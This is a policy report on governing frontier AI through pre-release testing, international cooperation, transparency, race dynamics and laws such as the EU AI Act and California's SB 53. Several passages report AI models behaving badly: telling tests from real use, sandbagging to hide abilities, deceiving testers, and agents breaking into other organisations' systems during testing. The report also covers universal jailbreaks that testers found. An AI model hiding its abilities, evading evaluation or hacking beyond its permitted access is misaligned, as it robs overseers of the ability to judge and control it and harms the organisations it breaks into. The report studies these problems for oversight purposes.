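# Proactive Oversight, International Cooperation and Transparent Research as Responses to Advanced AI Risk

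## The three responses and the problem they address

Proactive oversight, international cooperation and transparent research are three responses that governments, scientists and companies have proposed to the risks of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Proactive oversight means checks and powers that apply before a model causes harm, such as a compulsory safety test before release or a regulator's power to stop a training run. It differs from liability, under which a court decides afterwards who pays. International cooperation means governments working together to reduce these risks, through anything from common test methods and warning channels to treaties. Transparent research means that developers and scientists share what they learn about how models behave, how well safeguards work and what has gone wrong, which they may share with everyone or only with regulators and other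 developers.

This report concerns frontier models, general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The companies and laboratories that train them, called frontier developers, are chiefly American, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba follow. In September 2026 Mozilla put Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Two months later Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, thought the gap could reach nine months. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American champions against dozens of Chinese contenders that change over time, so an agreement that bound only today's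 best-known Chinese company would soon be out of date.

Three risks dominate the debate: misuse, accidents and loss of control. The International AI Safety Report 2026 covers all three. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, more than 100 experts wrote this survey of the evidence under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Misuse includes cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. A summary by the think tank BISI, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), highlights two findings: AI agents had reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions, and 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools had potential for misuse. Accidents are unintended failures, such as faulty code or misleading medical advice. Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate beyond anyone's control, a definition that ASIS International, an association of security professionals, takes from the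 same survey.

### The case for acting before harm

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) made an early case for all three responses in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. The 25 co-authors, from the United States, China, Europe and elsewhere, circulated the paper in 2023, and *Science* published it the following May. Their account of how people might lose control of AI starts with training. The reward signal rarely captures everything developers want, and the training data never covers every situation the model will meet. A model can therefore end up with goals that nobody chose. If it is also good at hacking, persuasion and planning, it might gain money and allies, or copy itself across servers like a computer worm, before anyone could intervene.

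Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to prepare by writing requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches set capability milestones and relax if progress slows. Outside auditors would have access to a model from the start of its development. Developers would have to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use by making a safety case, which is a structured argument based on evidence. Until such rules existed, companies would publish "if-then" commitments, naming the safeguards they would apply if a model showed a given dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues also wanted at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. According to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, the US government's AI safety institute had $10 million a year when the paper came out, while the Food and Drug Administration had $6.7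 billion.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, give several reasons not to rely on lawsuits and the market to keep AI safe, as we do for many other products with tolerable results. Buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model for themselves, and waiting to see which products fail is a poor method when a failure might be irreversible. A company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of damages gives it little reason to guard against a disaster that would cost far more.

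Bengio and colleagues concede that testing first has a weakness, because a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. The problem has since become harder because, according to BISI's summary, models have learned to tell a safety evaluation from ordinary use. These limits are a good reason to place the burden of proof on developers, and also a reason to doubt that a passed test proves much.

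### How the responses depend on one another

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued in September, contains all three responses on a single page. The signatories ask companies for transparent safety protocols, with mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation. They also ask United Nations members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

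None of these demands would achieve much alone. Oversight needs disclosure, at least to the overseers, because an evaluator with only a customer's access can miss abilities that a little further training would bring out. Bengio and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to inspect a model's internals and retrain it.

National rules need international cooperation because, as Askell and colleagues observe, AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so a strict country may lose them to a lax one with no gain in safety. Even if every company stayed, a foreign rival might overtake them. How likely that is depends on where the rival's progress comes from. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capabilities into those that are homegrown and those that derive from the United States through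 smuggled chips, espionage or distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). If the American share is large, a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, and today's gap in months is a poor guide to what would follow.

Cooperation in turn depends on oversight and transparent research. A government that has promised restraint will want to know whether its partner is keeping the same promise, and it learns that from tests and disclosures.

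### The race problem

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can express the fear of being overtaken precisely. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use numbers to set out the argument for racing before arguing against it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work.) Two countries, A and B, each choose to hold back or to race. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher is better.

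| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by also holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This situation is known as the prisoner's dilemma, and it depends only on the order of the numbers. The 4 stands for winning an advantage large enough to dominate everyone else, and the 0 for being at the mercy of a rival who has that advantage.

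*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the same result by algebra, defining a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. In this model, safety work slows capability growth, so whoever pauses alone becomes less secure, and both sides cut safety to the bare minimum. However, the formula has no term for a disaster that strikes both countries, and the two camps disagree about how large that term should be.

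Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the payoffs used to justify racing are wrong. They lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because a race raises the danger of losing control and of preventive war. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because rivals can steal the lone racer's models or sabotage its data centres, so it may not achieve domination. With these values, racing still ties with restraint if the other side holds back, and does better if the other side races. Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a country which races makes its rival more likely to race.

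Katzke and Futerman go further in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They take the racers' own premise, that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and follow it through. A rival that saw such a system coming might attack before it was finished. A system able to defeat the armies of great powers would be very dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and if they kept control, a handful of people could use it against their own democracy. Winning alone then looks much worse than joint restraint:

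| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now prefers to hold back if B does (10 against 2) and to race only if B races (1 against 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a rabbit. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applied both games to relations between states. A stag hunt has two stable outcomes, joint restraint and a joint race. Which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

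The two games need different treaties. Let p be the probability A assigns to B holding back. In the stag hunt, restraint is worth 10p to A and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so A should hold back whenever p exceeds one ninth. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is worth 3p and racing is worth 4p + 2(1 − p), so racing is better whatever the value of p. Trust therefore cannot help in the prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement has to change the payoffs, with inspections that catch cheating and penalties that make it unprofitable. In a stag hunt, an agreement mainly has to reassure each side that the other will hold back, and openness or a credible conditional promise may be enough.

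Reassurance can still be difficult. If joint restraint were worth 3 instead of 10 in the second table, A would hold back only if it thought B was more likely than not to do the same. Jervis also points out that leaders cannot bind their successors.

The game that the United States and China are in depends largely on how dangerous they believe the technology to be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe for a state that races. If the states think a catastrophe would do them little harm compared with losing, both race. If they think the harm would be enormous, both pause without needing an agreement. Between these extremes, they are in a stag hunt. In another case, the leader pauses and the laggard races because it sees a small chance to get ahead. This case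 is relevant when one country leads, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives it some experimental support, since players who fell behind in its game turned to unsafe choices.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two companies that can adjust their speed continuously. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading AI model gets ahead of that knowledge. Racing is the only equilibrium when the risk of disaster is low, pacing (waiting for safety knowledge to catch up) is the only one when the risk is high, and either can occur in between. Joint pacing is worth at least as much to the firms as joint racing once the yearly risk exceeds the extra profit growth that racing would bring. For example, if racing added ten percentage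 points a year to both firms' profit growth, the break-even risk would be about 10% a year. Fudenberg and Koh also found that disclosure directly supports cooperation, because secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. A firm that can hide new capabilities until release can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting.

Beliefs about the race can also cause it. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the Persian–Afghan border. Its author considered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, but never that neither might. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. If that story takes hold, China may feel compelled to race. According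 to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), talk of an arms race has already encouraged American politicians to sacrifice regulation.

### Objections to acting early

Rules introduced too early may be the wrong ones. Askell and colleagues warn that regulators who cannot measure a system's risk will be too strict or too lax, and that bad regulation can discourage innovation or even make the public less safe. Requirements that take effect only at a capability milestone partly address this problem, since they impose little burden if the capability never arrives. But they depend on measuring the capability, and the tests for doing so are weak.

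Other critics suspect that regulation would mainly protect the leading companies. Fudenberg and Koh record this worry and also note that several American AI executives support slowing down. Bengio and colleagues would spare small models and low-risk academic work and concentrate scrutiny on the few most powerful systems. This would protect university labs and small start-ups, but it would do less for a company trying to become the next frontier developer, which would face the full cost of compliance just as it began to threaten the incumbents.

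Delay also has drawbacks. Advanced AI might cure diseases and raise living standards, and people who would have benefited lose out if it comes later. Safety research may also suffer because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede, researchers learn most from studying the most capable models. Bengio and colleagues reply that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. They assert this without calculating it, and a reader who thinks catastrophe very unlikely need not accept it.

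Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that these responses focus too much on the models themselves. They expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but they think people and organisations will determine the pace of that transformation more than the technology will. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands will not be enough. They think the most neglected defence is societal resilience, the capacity of institutions and infrastructure to withstand attacks and failures and recover from them. They accept that slowing down can provide useful time, but warn against protecting existing arrangements for their own sake, as when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. American critical infrastructure shows this neglect of resilience,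 as its adoption of AI is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks, according to Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) in *Load-Bearing*.

Resilience could also make the race problem easier. Jervis argued that states that can survive being cheated can trust one another more easily, because they can wait to see what the other side does. In the tables above, greater resilience raises the payoff of 0 that a country receives when it holds back alone. Bengio and colleagues also want more work on resilience, but they expect sufficiently capable AI to get past human-made defences eventually, and think stronger defences will themselves require trustworthy AI.

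## Government testing of models before release

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), test frontier models before public release. They look mainly for abilities that threaten national security, such as hacking and help with biological weapons, and try to get past the safeguards meant to keep users from those abilities. They can test a model before release only with the developer's consent.

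### How a test works

A test starts with an access agreement. In May 2026 CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, following earlier partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. The new agreements provide for tests before and after release, joint research and work in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. An agreement also has to settle how the government will protect what it receives. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target.

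The developer then gives the testers an interface for sending the model instructions and having it work on tasks. If the public version refuses to write an attack program, the testers learn something about its safeguards but not whether it could have written the program. Developers therefore often give CAISI a version with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers may also ask for internal information, and the Congressional Research Service expects questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of the developer's own attempts to make it misbehave.

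Testers then try to draw out everything the model can do, which is called elicitation. A model that fails at a task in a chat window may succeed if it has a command line, can run and correct its own code, and has enough time. Testers write software that gives the model these tools, try different instructions and repeat the task. They also set a budget of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A larger budget can improve performance, and an attacker needs money but no particular skill to increase it. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne et al., 2026) reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

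The Chinese company Moonshot launched its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes tested the model and published their findings on 23 July, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). People were already using the model by then, but Moonshot had not yet published the weights, a step that nobody can reverse.

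The institutes used two tests. One of them, ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each one into a working attack, and it gets credit for each stage it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The strongest models reached it on 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average.

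The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best models did so in six and seven. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same help from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

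The testers then have to compare the scores with some level of danger. They can compare one model with another, as most of the Kimi K3 report does, or test whether a model can do a particular harmful thing. The institutes concluded from the one completed attack that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone gives it a way in. But the simulated network had no defenders, did not penalize actions that would set off alarms, and contained a deliberately built route to the goal. No formula converts a score in such an environment into a risk for a real company.

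Finally, the testers report their findings to the developer, which can then fix any problems. They also share the results within government and can choose whether to publish them. The developer normally decides whether to release the model, and neither institute can veto the release.

### The British and American testers

The British institute opened in November 2023 and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is a research body, not a regulator. In 2025 it had an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. The American institute had a budget of $10 million. The government renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and it appears as CAISSI in NIST's newest documents.

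By the end of 2025, UK AISI had tested more than 30 models. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that remained unreleased. These totals are hard to compare because UK AISI's counts models and CAISI's counts evaluations, which can include tests after release.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reports that in early 2024 the models the institute tested completed about a tenth of the hacking tasks it rates as apprentice level, and that by 2025 models completed half. Safeguards also improved. The institute's experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request) for one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. They still found one in every system they tested.

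CAISI has published more about Chinese models than about the American models at the frontier. It judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, to be about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026). In June 2026 officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed sources cited by the *Wall Street Journal* and relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause cannot have been complete, since CAISI later published assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. All three are Chinese, and American models appear in the Kimi K3 assessment only for comparison.

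Members of both parties have objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House that open findings help other researchers and asked it to let CAISI publish where possible. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and listed its changes of leadership. The administration removed Collin Burns four days after he took over in April, his successor Chris Fall resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST then filled in. Testing depends on developers trusting the people they give their most valuable product to, and such turnover makes trust harder to build.

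### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the new order, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models reach that level.

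The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers can ask whether a model under development is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities.

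The testing window lasts at most thirty days, and the order sets no minimum. It ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. The order sets no penalty for developers that don't take part and gives the government no power to block a launch. It also defines covered models only by their hacking ability, so it would exclude a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking. The Congressional Research Service says the voluntary design leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks.

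The White House declared the framework complete on 3 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with more than ten companies and told them that open-weight models would be exempt from this round of testing, according to 高's *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (2026), published by the Chinese business news service Yicai. The exemption is a serious gap because a developer can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall published weights.

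The government has shown the framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared, and on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed what remained unknown in *The Many Open Questions*. One open question is whether the framework restricts sharing models with foreign governments.

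Secrecy has some justification. If developers knew the test questions, they could train their models to do well or badly on them, and a detailed account of what a model can attack would be useful to criminals. These reasons apply to the contents of the tests, but hardly to the rules on who is eligible for early access or how long a review lasts. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders will learn neither the criteria nor the reasoning behind any result. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes smaller companies' commercial complaint that competitors who have read the rules can prepare for them, while companies that were not invited cannot.

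The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies another weakness. The NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and the government would still make the final decision. Using outside assessors would take more time and money, but it would allow the tests to remain secret.

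The main development since October is that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed in early December to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They had promised the White House in September that they would accept such audits. The promise is still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

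### The dispute over licensing

Some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new medicines in the United States. But Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. An article on the legal site Just Security argues that the president could not have created such a system by this order, because it would need authority from Congress and the courts would soon stop an attempt to do without it. The technology industry's reaction is also consistent with the order being voluntary. Jason Oxman, head of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, told CIO Dive that America leads when it relies on voluntary frameworks and not on regulation.

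The opposing case rests on what happened next. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, describes the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable, and the public lost access altogether as a result. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to officials. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying this should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July news came that the administration had approved a broad launch.

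The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) concludes from this sequence that the framework is voluntary in name only. Its author, Adam Conner, also wrote the October list of open questions, and the Center often criticizes the Trump administration. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank on the right, had reached the same conclusion in June. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University whom 高 quotes, calls the arrangement a system of soft compliance. She thinks companies cannot really refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

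These events don't refute the legal argument, because the government stopped Anthropic's models with export controls, not with the order. But a developer planning a launch has to consider every power the government might use, and after June it had good reason to fear that launching against the government's wishes would end in a forced withdrawal. Two cases within two weeks are enough to change how a company behaves, though they are not much evidence of a permanent system.

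If this is licensing, it lacks the usual published criteria, decision deadline and right of appeal. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic itself favours compulsory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, according to 高, while Google prefers voluntary audits verified by an independent body under federal supervision.

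### How much a clean result proves

A stronger power to block releases would be worth little if the tests missed the danger. Part of the difficulty is statistical. Suppose that testers make 300 independent attempts to get forbidden help from a model, and every attempt fails. If the safeguards' true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in 300 attempts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this probability is 5%:

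(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives approximately the highest failure rate that the test has not ruled out at this level of confidence. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero.

Suppose people use the model five million times a day, and one request in a thousand asks for the forbidden kind of help. A failure rate of 1% would let through 50 of those 5,000 requests every day. If the failure could happen in any use, such as an AI agent deleting the wrong files, the same rate would mean 50,000 failures a day. To bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts without a failure, and even then the model could fail five times a day.

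If a model's safeguards fail on 1% of attempts, a persistent attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures and look for weak points, which is why UK AISI's experts can find a jailbreak in systems that would refuse hundreds of routine harmful requests. Attempts in a test are also seldom fully independent, and testers learn much less from 300 rewordings of one question than from 300 different questions.

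The same arithmetic applies when testers measure a dangerous ability. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, all ten attempts would fail 35% of the time, and the testers might then have reported that the model could not complete the attack. Its result of 0 out of 41 on the last stage of ExploitBench is consistent with a true rate as high as about 7%, if we treat the 41 vulnerabilities as a random sample of similar ones.

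Testers need more time and better access to make more attempts. The institutes ran only a selection of their hacking tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, and their overall estimate of its hacking ability came from a single benchmark. CAISI's agreements allow access after release, so testers can keep working while evidence from real use comes in. Releasing a model in stages also helps, because the developer can watch thousands of real uses before allowing millions.

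### Models that recognise a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, but models have learned to tell the two apart, as the last section noted. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured this ability with 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would identify the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

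Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret when the model recognises the test, even though recognising it does not mean cheating. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic reported that the outside evaluator Apollo Research had seen no serious problems in a brief examination. However, the model had so often remarked that it was probably being tested that Apollo did not consider the results strong evidence either way and gave no formal assessment. In August 2026, UK AISI reportedly warned that leading models had shown unprecedented deception and autonomous attacks in its tests. So models do still misbehave under observation, and tests can reveal problems even when good results are uninformative.

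A model could also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, staged a contest at UK AISI to see whether testers would notice. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately did badly on certain tasks, and another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Studying the models' answers failed because a sandbagging model can convincingly imitate a weaker one. Studying their internal workings looked more promising but also misled the team.

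Further training on a single correct demonstration of the task worked better, restoring the sandbagging models to their full ability. It sometimes improved honest models too, so it is a poor way to detect sandbagging. But testers who want to know how dangerous a model could become do not need to know whether it was sandbagging. They can use this method only if the developer lets them retrain the model or retrains it for them. They also need someone who can demonstrate the task correctly, and correct demonstrations will become harder to produce as models surpass experts.

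Another remedy is to make tests look more like ordinary work, for instance by building them from records of real use. Developers can also look inside the model for signs that it has detected a test, suppress those signs and see whether its behaviour changes. The model may still detect the test with either method, and more capable models will probably be better at detecting tests.

### Risks before release

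Even a perfect test just before release would come too late for some risks. Developers use their models internally before launch to write code and do research, and a model can cause harm during that time. Nolan reports that by August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that one of their models had broken into another organisation's systems during testing. Executive Order 14409 does little about this because its 30-day window counts back from release to trusted partners, so a developer could use a model internally for months before the window opened.

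CAISI's work on unreleased models shows that government testers can sometimes get access earlier if the developer agrees. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks voluntary reports from companies have proved insufficient. Arnold wants governments to see more of how developers use models internally, require them to report incidents, and have the power to investigate serious ones. Bengio and colleagues' proposal to give auditors access from the start of development would go further. Auditors would test a model repeatedly as its abilities grew, and their right of access would not depend on the developer's launch plans.

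## Laws that bind frontier developers

The British and American institutes can test a model before release only if its developer agrees. But by December 2026, the European Union, California and South Korea had laws in force that impose specific duties on developers of models trained with the most computing power. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. China has no law written for frontier models, but its rules on public AI services apply to them.

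| | Trigger | Main duties | Supervisor | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the Commission | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it, report serious incidents | AI Office of the European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
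| **California, SB 53** | More than 10²⁶ operations; for most duties, also revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | Close to California's | Close to California's | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat | January 2027 |
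| **China, Interim Measures on generative AI** | Offering generative AI to the public in China | Security assessment, registration, rules on data and content | Cyberspace Administration | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws | August 2023 |
| **South Korea, AI Basic Act** | At least 10²⁶ operations, plus other conditions | Manage risks throughout the model's life and report the results | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) | January 2026, with fines deferred for at least a year |

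For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum penalty is $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite passing the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or its number of users.

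Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

These duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts draft a more detailed Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show another way that it meets the Act's requirements. The Code's safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A signatory writes a framework that sets the level of each risk it will accept. Before release, it tests the model against that framework, normally with help from independent evaluators, and explains in a report to the AI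 Office why the remaining risk is acceptable.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) sets out the powers it gained on that date. It can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model itself (Article 92), order corrections, up to taking the model off the European market (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101). Neither the British nor the American institute can take a model off the market, but the Commission has few people to use this power. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people.

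The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about Article 55. In October it sent further requests about break-ins that had occurred during testing that summer. An OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model had got into the systems of three other organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

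In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to unnamed people cited by Bloomberg and relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and it had issued no fines.

The outcome of the two cases could depend on a conflict within the Act. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the break-ins. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. Stanciuc's sources suggest that the Commission might treat the break-ins as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives that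 reading some support, though it applies only to models that the Act covers. The companies would have a good defence if the models were still unreleased, but a weaker one if they were already on sale. If the lawyers are right, the EU's rules have the same gap for internal use as Executive Order 14409.

### California, New York and the federal government

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies more on disclosure than on official inspection. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents this as a way to ease the choice between regulating too early and too late. The law lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence, which the state can check and use to write better rules later.

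California's SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. If the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

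In the first prominent test of SB 53, the state said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold for a report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI agent can therefore hack another company without its developer having to tell the state.

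Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames the governor's 2024 veto of his earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to hire outside auditors. Even the milder SB 53 lost some provisions to industry lobbying, according to Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

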